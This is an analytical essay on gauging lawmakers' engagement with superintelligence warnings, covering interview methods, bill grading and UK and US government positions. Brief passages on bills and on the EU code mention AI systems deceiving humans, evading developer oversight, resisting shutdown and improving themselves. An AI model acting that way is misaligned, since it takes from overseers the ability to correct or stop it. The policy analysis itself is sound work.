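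In García Martínez's experience, the names of worried experts were very persuasive. She advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because a campaigner lacks the authority to make it convincingly. Instead, she shows people the 2023 letter and lets them read the signatories' names, and some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Parliamentarians also liked newspaper articles, which they often asked to keep, and comparisons with bridges and medicines, which their makers must show to be safe. ControlAI also showed them a YouGov poll it had commissioned, in which 79% of respondents wanted a UK AI regulator.

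Busy politicians can reasonably defer to experts, but this means they can endorse the warning without understanding it. A politician who signed because of the experts' names might also change their mind after seeing an equally impressive list of people who disagree.

Her posts also help explain why peers' speeches in January 2026 had so much in common. The first, published on LessWrong in May 2025, recommends several memorable points that politicians can repeat. Two of them, the 3% remark by Anthropic's head and the idea that AI is "grown, not built", also came up in the Lords. The peers could have found these points elsewhere, but ControlAI's briefings are a more likely explanation than coincidence.

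García Martínez reveals almost nothing about what politicians say only in private. She once took notes so frantically that a parliamentarian became uneasy, "perhaps because they said something not meant for broad sharing". She understandably doesn't repeat it, since doing so would discourage others from confiding in her. So we can't tell from her posts how many people privately agreed with her but refused to sign.

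### How far to trust these accounts

ControlAI benefits if its briefings appear to work and if lawmakers appear ignorant, because it wants funding to inform them. Andrea's account ends by inviting donors to get in touch. Nobody independent sat in on the meetings or counted the objections, and she describes only people who had agreed to a meeting.

García Martínez is more believable when she reports things that campaigners would rather not hear. She warns that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she looks for actions, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event. This is sensible, although a parliamentarian could do all three out of kindness. Her remark about chicken recipes also makes the briefings sound less successful than campaigners might like.

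In her second post she describes slow early growth, then steady growth, then support spreading more easily after around 40 to 50 supporters, and she concludes that the message is now spreading "faster and faster". But ControlAI collected signatures more slowly in early 2026 than in 2025. She may have been thinking of debates and articles, which did become more frequent.

Other observations seem more useful, at least as hypotheses. García Martínez expected meetings with Labour and Conservative politicians to feel different, but found that party mattered less than personal background, such as having studied computer science, worked on environmental problems or had a child who works in technology. Comparing the biographies of signatories with those of other members of the same party would be an easy way to test this.

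### Asking without revealing the subject

An interviewer from ControlAI can't find out whether people were already thinking about superintelligence, because her visit prompts them to think about it. In Innovation Network's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, Julia Coffman and Ehren Reed describe a way around this called the *bellwether interview*, which the Harvard Family Research Project developed to find out where an issue stands on the policy agenda. A bellwether is an influential person who has to follow many issues, and whose views may therefore indicate where policy is heading.

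The method has four steps:

1. Choose bellwethers from several fields, such as politics, the civil service, business and the media. Some should have no connection with the issue.
2. Invite them to discuss a range of policy issues without telling them which one the study is about. AEA365, a blog on evaluation, lists this as one of the method's defining features.
3. Begin with the whole agenda and gradually narrow the questions down to the issue.
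4. Analyse whether people raise the issue themselves, how they talk about it and whether they expect anyone to act.

*Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes how the Harvard Family Research Project used the method to study universal preschool in California. The interviewers first asked for the top three issues on the state's policy agenda, "not just issues related to children". This wording is a little unfortunate, because it mentions the subject the interviewers were trying not to steer people towards. In *Eval11 Session 690*, Mumford and Cook (2011) adapted the method to evaluate a campaign for library funding, so it can work for subjects that rarely make headlines.

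### A short protocol for superintelligence

A study at Westminster might interview 40 people: 12 MPs, eight peers, eight officials or ministerial advisers, six political journalists and six lobbyists who work on other subjects. At least half should be people who have never spoken publicly about AI. The researchers should draw names at random within each group and record refusals. The invitation would describe "a 30-minute conversation about the policy agenda", and the interviewer should not work for a campaign or an AI company.

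The questions, in order:

1. What are the three most important issues on the policy agenda at Westminster right now?
2. Which issues get too little attention today but will matter a lot in five years?
3. What concerns you most about new technologies, if anything?
4. What should the government be most concerned about when it comes to AI?
5. Some people say that AI could become far more capable than humans and escape our control. Have you come across this argument? How does it go, and what do you make of it?
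6. Do you expect Parliament to pass a law about this in the next two years? Why, or why not?
7. Have you ever said in public what you have just told me? If not, what has stopped you?

After every issue that someone names in the first four questions, the interviewer asks, "What about it?" This is needed because "AI" by itself could mean jobs, deepfakes or electricity bills. An answer counts only if the person refers to people losing control of AI or to AI destroying humanity. Each interviewee gets one score, based on the first answer that counts:

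| Score | First answer that counts |
|---|---|
| 4 | Question 1 or 2, before the interviewer has mentioned technology |
| 3 | Question 3, before the interviewer has mentioned AI |
| 2 | Question 4, before the interviewer has mentioned losing control |
| 1 | Question 5, if the person has heard the argument |
| 0 | None: the person has not heard it |

Suppose a journalist answers the first question with "AI", explains that she means unemployment, and brings up extinction only at question 4. She scores 2. An MP scores 4 if he complains at question 2 that colleagues will soon be wasting their time on killer robots taking over the world, even if he thinks the idea is ridiculous. The score measures attention, so the researchers should separately record whether each person agrees with the warning and whether they can explain it. Two people should score every transcript without knowing whose it is.

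With only 40 interviews, the percentages would be rough. If four people scored 4, the share scoring 4 among similar people could plausibly be from about 4% to 23%. The results would be most useful if the researchers repeated the study a year later with new people. They would need to finish each round within two or three weeks, because people at Westminster gossip and someone would soon work out the real subject. At the end of each interview, they should reveal the real subject and let the person withdraw.

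### Rating politicians one by one

Bellwether interviews describe the mood among influential people, but a campaign also needs to know where particular politicians stand. According to BetterEvaluation's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, the other method, *policymaker ratings*, measures political will or support for an issue among a defined group of policymakers. The group might be a committee or a whole legislature, so the total number of policymakers is known from the start.

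First, the evaluators list every politician in the group and recruit raters who know the politicians well. The raters score each politician on three scales: how much the politician supports the issue, how much influence they have over it, and how confident the rater is in those two scores. The raters then compare scores and discuss the differences. Repeating the exercise later shows whose support has changed.

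Reporting support and influence separately is important. Multiplying the scores would make a backbencher with 4 for support and 1 for influence look identical to a party whip with 1 for support and 4 for influence, although only the whip can deliver hundreds of votes. The confidence scores show where a rating is little more than a guess.

The quality of the ratings depends on the raters, who are often campaigners, and politicians are mostly on their best behaviour with campaigners. For superintelligence, it would be better to have a campaigner, a lobbyist for an AI company and a parliamentary journalist score each politician separately before discussing their scores.

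Insiders can badly misjudge what politicians will sign. When García Martínez first showed ControlAI's statement to some MPs and staff, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians went on to sign it. Evaluators could check their raters by asking them to predict, before the next public letter comes out, which politicians will sign it.

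## Bills, amendments and laws

Bills are public, so they are easier to study than politicians' private opinions. But whether a law has passed does not by itself show whether warnings about superintelligence succeeded. Judging that also requires knowing what the bill contains, how far it got and what else could explain the result.

### Three scales for a bill

A bill or law can be graded on three separate scales:

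- *Subject.* The text may ignore loss of control, mention it only in its findings (opening paragraphs that give reasons and have no legal force), list it among several risks that someone must deal with, or be mainly about it.
- *Progress.* The text may be a draft, or members may have introduced it, passed it through committee, voted for it in a full chamber or enacted it.
- *Force.* If enacted, the text may bind nobody, bind officials only, oblige companies to disclose things and accept inspections, or oblige them to stop.

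Force and subject each need their own scale, because even the strictest bill binds nobody until it becomes law, and keywords are a misleading guide to what a bill would do. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published a bill in 2026 whose findings quote the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, but its main clause is a moratorium on building AI data centres. A moratorium might well slow the arrival of superintelligence, but a company could still build it in the data centres it already has. Keyword searches of federal documents have also become less useful since 29 September, when, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed the order renaming AI.

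| Measure | Does it address loss of control? | Progress by December 2026 | Whom it binds, or would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Mainly about it | Introduced; in committee in both chambers | Companies and individuals, who could not build superintelligence |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Mainly about it | Introduced at most | Companies, which would have to be able to shut their systems down |
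| FRONTIER Act (US) | Covers catastrophic risk; a rewrite adds AI that builds its successors | Introduced; in committee | Large developers, whose work an official could halt in an emergency |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz bill (US) | Not in Cruz's description | Draft, unpublished in September | Undecided in public |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Names it among several risks | Introduced | Developers of the largest models, which would need testing before release |
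| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (US) | Covers AI that builds its successors | Introduced | Federal testers; companies take part voluntarily |
| State laws of California, New York and Illinois | California's and New York's list it among several risks | Enacted; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | In California and New York, large developers, which must publish safety plans and report incidents |
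| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Mainly about it | Introduced, without government support | Developers, who could not build superintelligence |
| *Guardrails for Growth* (UK committee report) | Indirectly, through a power to pause training | Recommendation | Nobody, unless the government acts on it |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | The code names it as one of four main risks | In force | Companies, which must assess and reduce the risk |

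The measures that are mainly about losing control have made the least progress. The enacted ones treat it as one item on a list.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the earlier date as the date of introduction, but Sanders's office was still calling the bill "forthcoming legislation" then. A petition by the campaign group Food & Water Watch lists the Senate bill as S. 5493 and the House bill as H.R. 10538.

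The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the two dates. The first summary covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. That would include AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI, according to Axios. The bill might therefore have outlawed a product already on sale under the first definition.

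The later definition, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A system that met only the second condition would still be illegal.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", because nobody could safely test whether a finished system was able to disempower humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions. Such abilities are easier to test for, but today's chatbots can already deceive people, so how much the bill prohibited would depend on how officials interpreted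 its wording.

Summaries of the bill need checking against one another. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would bar the "release" of superintelligence, but the sponsors would ban developing it at all. The law firm also defines superintelligence partly as the ability to keep running when a human tries to shut it down, which sounds more like one of the precursors. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* says a new federal department would eliminate "shutdown commands", but the sponsors want the department to remove an AI's ability to *subvert* those commands. Anyone grading bills from news reports would make similar mistakes.

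The sponsors' summaries contain no compute threshold, meaning an amount of training computation above which a law applies. The AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update. Officials can use a company's records to check whether a model exceeds such a threshold, but the threshold does not cover dangerous models trained with less computation. Defining superintelligence by its abilities avoids that gap but leads to arguments about what a system can do.

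Under the Ban Act, people could go to prison for up to 20 years. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison term applies to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property. A court could also force a company to dissolve and stop doing business for good, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

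The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The pause would affect companies immediately, whether or not superintelligence is possible. A politician could support just the permanent ban or just the pause, but can only sponsor the bill as a whole.

Crowell & Moring name only one cosponsor, Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The same report gave the bill "long odds". The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the danger, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured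 approach". ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objected that banning advances in AI would mean giving up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Casar replied to such concerns by pointing out that the bill would not pause all AI.

### Bills with a better chance

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. It had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and 11 by mid-November. Including Obernolte, that is 12 members, or 2.8% of the House.

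The bill would require the largest developers to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. It goes beyond transparency by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The *Los Angeles Times* column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal yet, and Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone could control superintelligence, called it a "positive step". But waiting until a catastrophe is imminent might be too late, and Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act earlier.

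In December the bill was still in committee. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote it with Obernolte, was reworking it and might go ahead without him. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to arrive this way, because each generation of AI could build the next one faster than people could check it.

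Legislators have proposed three quite different ways to handle recursive self-improvement:

1. *Measure it.* George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would have federal testers track how well AI does AI research, and let them ask companies how much work no human reviews. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, companies could still decline to take part.
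2. *Audit it.* Trahan's rewrite would require companies to disclose what they are doing and let auditors examine it.
3. *Prohibit it.* Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

Supporters of all three take the same danger seriously enough to write a bill about it, but they disagree about how much a company should have to give up.

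Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Crowell & Moring report that Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress. The bill only works if a shutdown does. Someone who expects a superintelligence to resist being switched off would say that the order might come too late for anyone to carry out. The bill could still be useful for the weaker systems that come first.

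The bill that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were working on seemed most likely to pass. People who spoke to Gold in September called it the only viable option before 2027. Cruz described it as a bill on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which seems to mean people misusing AI. Klobuchar spoke more generally about the risks posed by AI systems, so the final text might cover more than misuse. When Democrats take over the Senate in January, Thune will no longer be majority leader and so will not control whether the bill gets a vote.

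Coding politicians from their quotations alone can miss concerns that appear in their bills. A strict reading of the quotations in *What Washington Says About AGI* would drop Hawley and Blumenthal from the list of members worried about losing control. Yet their bill names loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior" among the risks to be tested for. It would also have officials help Congress work out whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or exceed human oversight, according to the text on congress.wiki.

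### What the states have enacted

California's legislature passed a much tougher AI bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Wiener won a seat in the US House in November 2026.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also report certain incidents to the state. Violations can be fined up to $1 million, a small sum for the companies the law applies to. The law sets no level of risk at which a company has to stop.

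New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, and its final form closely resembles California's law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and that Trahan's office listed it with California's and New York's as laws that the FRONTIER Act would "federalize".

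A federal law that overrides state AI laws could make regulation weaker or stronger. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. If Congress passed the June version, a campaigner could count it as one more AI safety law, even though it would override those of three states.

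### The United Kingdom

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. More than 70 parliamentarians asked the prime minister to support it, but it will probably lapse at the end of the session unless ministers change their minds and give it parliamentary time.

An amendment can avoid that problem by attaching an idea to a bill the government already wants to pass. New clause 12 (NC12) was proposed as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services and their suppliers from hackers. NC12 has not become law, but that is weak evidence of what MPs think about its subject, because MPs usually vote with their party.

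*Guardrails for Growth*, a report by a Commons committee, proposes a statutory regulator with the power to pause the training of AI models, a stronger power than any in the state laws. Ministers usually reply to a committee's report within two months, but they don't have to accept anything in it. Still, MPs from several parties agreed on the text, which takes more negotiation than agreeing to a campaigner's statement. The word "growth" in the title suggests that the MPs expected to persuade ministers with economic arguments.

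### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mentions "unintended issues of control" in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. Its articles require companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

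A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply with the Act. It names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

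The code is the measure in force that comes closest to the campaigners' warning, but hardly any elected politicians had to endorse that warning for the code to exist. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Most of the Act's 113 articles concern other subjects, such as facial recognition and software for screening job applicants. Independent experts then wrote the code, with Yoshua Bengio chairing one of the working groups, and MEPs never voted on its list of four risks. The 523 votes are therefore a poor measure of how many MEPs were worried about losing control of AI.

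### Does the lack of a law show that the warning failed?

Congress numbers its bills in order, so H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 imply that members had introduced about 16,000 bills since January 2025. Members of the previous Congress introduced roughly as many, and 274 of them, fewer than 2%, became law. This rate somewhat understates a proposal's chances, because many bills pass as part of larger ones. In November, for example, members were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

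The Ban Act has also had very little time. It was introduced only 102 days before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members spent many of those days campaigning. Less alarming AI bills have stalled too. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of them in September. In July, a House committee approved eleven bills that had been split off from Obernolte and Trahan's draft, on subjects such as research funding and teacher training. None had reached the floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

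How much to conclude from a result depends on how much likelier it would be if legislators accepted the warning than if they didn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if they accept it / chance if they don't)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that most members of Congress accept the warning. The probabilities below are invented.

| Result | Chance if most accept the warning | Chance if most don't | Probability that most accept it, starting from 50% |
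|---|---|---|---|
| No ban within 102 days | 90% | 99.9% | 47% |
| A ban within 102 days | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| A transparency law within two years | 40% | 25% | 62% |

With these numbers, the lack of a ban is almost no evidence either way. Repeated failure to pass one would be stronger evidence. If a Congress that accepted the warning had a 20% chance of passing a ban, five such Congresses in a row would fail to pass one about a third of the time. Ten years without a ban would then reduce the probability that Congress had accepted the warning from 50% to about 25%.

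That calculation leaves out the president, who can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported a ban, they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. If no ban becomes law before Trump's term ends in January 2029, that may reflect his views more than Congress's.

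A better argument for counting the lack of a law against the warning is that Congress can act on AI when it wants to. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires websites to remove nonconsensual sexual images within 48 hours of notice, became law in May 2025, according to a tracker by Steptoe (2026). But that law protects identifiable victims and cost AI developers little, so it was far easier to support than a ban on a technology that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build. Its passage shows that gridlock alone doesn't explain why Congress has passed nothing on superintelligence, but not that members have considered the warning and rejected it.

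The lack of a British law is more informative. Labour's manifesto promised one, and a UK government with a large majority can usually pass a priority bill within a year. After 29 months, this government had not done so. This is fairly strong evidence that ministers did not consider the matter urgent, but much weaker evidence about backbenchers, who have had no government bill to vote on.

### Does a passed law show that it succeeded?

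Politicians can have good reasons to vote for transparency rules even if they have never worried about superintelligence. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill, favored a federal law partly because it would replace state laws. She said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

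The FRONTIER Act would have government license competing organisations to check AI models, an idea that Fathom, the nonprofit that wants earlier powers to intervene, has promoted for years. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told the same conference as Obernolte that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. Developers may be sincere, but they also gain from a single set of rules that they mostly follow already. A bill that is easy to agree on is a poor test of who accepts the warning, so the transparency law in the table raises the probability only from 50% to 62%.

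Particular clauses can be better evidence of concern than the law as a whole. Legislators might require companies to report cyberattacks for many reasons, but a requirement to disclose how far AI is building its own successors is hard to explain without concern about people losing control of the process. California's clause about models that get around oversight is similarly hard to explain without that concern. Even so, these clauses are evidence only about whoever wrote them and fought to keep them in. Other legislators may have voted for the bill because their party supported it.

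Provisions dropped from one bill to the next can also show how far politicians have engaged with the risk. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53, which left out that duty but required developers to publish plans for dealing with the danger. The warning had some influence on both texts, but Newsom accepted only the weaker duty.

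An advocate could object that this standard is too demanding, because legislators support laws on every subject for different reasons. Many who voted for clean air laws presumably cared more about jobs in their district than about public health, and the air still got cleaner. This is a good objection if the question is whether a law reduces the danger, but it doesn't help show how many legislators believe in the danger, which a count of laws often seems to measure.

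### Symbolic legislation

Legislation is *symbolic* when it mainly expresses a view or reassures the public but does little to achieve what it promises. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that this is common in regulation. In his account, the public hears that the government has acted and loses interest, while organised companies stay involved and make sure the rules barely affect them.

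A bill may be called symbolic because it has no chance of passing, as its sponsors may know, or a law may be called symbolic because it requires almost nothing and so passes easily. The Ban Act may be symbolic in the first sense, but it cannot be in the second, since it includes an enforcement agency, prison terms and a list of forbidden capabilities. The White House accord of 29 September isn't a law, but it resembles the second kind. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation.

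Three questions help to identify a law that is symbolic in Edelman's sense: whether it requires anyone to do something they were not already doing, whether an official with staff and money can check that they did it, and whether the penalty is large enough to matter to the company. California's law does reasonably well on the first two and poorly on the third. The EU's law does better on penalties, but how much effect it has will depend on whether the Commission is willing to use its power to withdraw a large American company's model from the market.

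Bills with no chance of passing can still influence later proposals. Abdul El-Sayed, who was elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, based his own AI framework on Sanders and Casar's bill and added a ban on recursive self-improvement. In Britain, three MPs from different parties introduced a climate change bill in 2005, which failed. Three sessions later, the government introduced its own bill, which became the Climate Change Act 2008.

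The influence of a failed bill is easy to overstate, however. Trahan and Obernolte both signed the House letter of May 2026, which asked officials to monitor how well AI can do AI research, so Trahan had thought about the problem before the Ban Act existed. In September, Casar stressed that his bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Trahan was adding duties on the same subject two months later, but the bill may not have prompted them.

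What sponsors do after introducing a bill is a better guide to whether they want it to pass. They can look for cosponsors from the other party, ask for a hearing and give up parts of the text to gain votes. Sanders and Casar said their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress, and Democrats have now done so. From January, Casar can ask committee chairs from his own party for a hearing, and they will have to decide whether to give the bill one of their limited dates.

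## Ministers, heads of government and access to them

A campaign could win over 200 backbenchers and still get nothing, because British ministers control most of the Commons' time. The support of one prime minister could get it a government bill. The engagement of heads of government is also easier to assess than that of most politicians, because they have to answer for what they do about a danger as well as what they say.

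### What changed in London

Burnham's government refused to back a ban on superintelligence in September 2026 but left room for other measures. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a three-sentence digest of a Guardian story, reports that ministers were "exploring future interventions".

On 30 November, Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, and asked them to see that day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him about AI, published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, and *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes more of it. The institute's leaders wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and warned that clear evidence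 of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it was under way.

The table compares the government's position on the two dates. Its source for the second date is the announcement in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

| Question | September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could people lose control of AI? | Burnham spoke of risks to national security | Yes: the world is near a "dangerous tipping point" |
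| Should the UK ban superintelligence? | No | No change announced |
| Should a new law bind the developers of the most advanced AI? | "Exploring future interventions" | No bill announced; Burnham asks companies to be transparent |
| What should the G20 do? | Put AI at the top of its agenda | The same, plus agree four safeguards in a "Manchester Compact" |

Burnham endorsed the danger message in his own name and told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before doing so. When Keir Starmer faced the same committee as prime minister in April 2025, he weighed the risks of rolling AI out across public services against "huge opportunities" (Dunton, 2025, *PM acknowledges 'risks' with increased use of AI in government*). The contrast is between two people, so it shows a large change in the government's position rather than in one person's views.

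There is some evidence that Burnham changed his mind too. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* quotes him admitting that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. Prime ministers don't often volunteer that they were slow to see something, so this is more believable than a general expression of concern.

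But he endorsed something narrower than the campaigners' warning. The announcement uses neither "superintelligence" nor "extinction", and the harm he described to MPs was "significant" rather than total. He also read out the institute's statement of its own uncertainty. His AI minister has gone further and said he is worried about human extinction, as Lynch reported.

Some of the evidence Burnham gave for urgency was also about hacking. He told MPs that someone had used AI tools in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown of those reports, and investigators had not established who attacked the department, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The AI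 Security Institute's best-known measurements, also about hacking, found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. An AI that hacks well for criminals would be a serious problem even if it always followed their instructions.

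The government barely changed its position on restriction. It promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but only to commit itself to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. In March, Sobel and other MPs had proposed a much stronger amendment to the same bill, NC12, which lgonza says would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

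The new Cabinet committee is harder to grade. Burnham will chair it himself, which is a commitment of some kind because a prime minister's time is scarce, but the committee's job is to "unlock the opportunities of AI" as well as to manage it safely. The £500 million added in the Budget is also hard to grade, because it covers testing advanced AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement doesn't break down the total.

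### What the Manchester Compact would require

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree the compact at their leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would have four safeguards:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
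4. AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second safeguard resembles what California already requires of large developers. The third also has a precedent there. In September, California became the first state to enact rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Indian Express. Burnham suggested that evaluators might work inside the companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator published about its safety work. Burnham replied that some companies had told him intervention was needed.

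How demanding the compact is will depend mostly on the first safeguard. The AI Security Institute's letter found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Suppose that developers had to prove that people could step in before they built such a system. They couldn't prove it today, so the rule would work much like the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. If regulators instead had to prove that a system was out of control, the rule would stop almost nothing until it was too late. Burnham's wording is compatible with both. (LBC reported this safeguard as meaning that users can tell the AI when it has gone wrong, which any chatbot already allows.)

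None of the four safeguards would limit how fast companies develop AI. In an essay that November, Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, proposed legislation that included measures to manage the pace, according to IBTimes UK. On this point at least, he was publicly asking governments for more restriction than the prime minister was.

The parliamentarians who wrote to Burnham in September wanted him to build "a coalition of the willing", as Stan quotes, but the G20 includes the United States, which is plainly unwilling. That same month, it pressed the other members to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. The G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. A coalition without the Americans could start sooner, but it would leave out the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

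Burnham's timing is also a problem, because he called for urgent action but set a target a year away. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then, according to The Straits Times. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government could also do more at home in the meantime. Stuart Harvey, who runs the company Datactic, told ITPro that the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating there, whether or not the companies agree.

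### Trump and the word "superintelligence"

In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That week, Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said his concern was "if we don't win AI", as quoted in The Indian Express.

Trump has therefore heard the warning about AI's dangers and rejected it. His answer doesn't show how well he understands the argument, because someone who had studied it for years and someone who had only seen the headline could both have given that answer. He does think AI needs some control. He posted that month that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

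Burnham and President Trump both use the word "guardrails", but for nearly opposite policies. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that even people in the AI companies were worried about the lack of guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase", and that he wanted a conversation about global guardrails so that everyone was "talking the same language".

The term "superintelligence" has also become less useful as a search term since Trump renamed AI. The US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. A search for the term would find the American body's name but miss Burnham's announcement, which is much closer to what campaigners mean by it.

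In October, Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Choosing such a senior official suggests that Trump considers AI important for national security, which he had already said many times. The appointment would be evidence of engagement with superintelligence risk only if Clayton's instructions covered losing control of AI.

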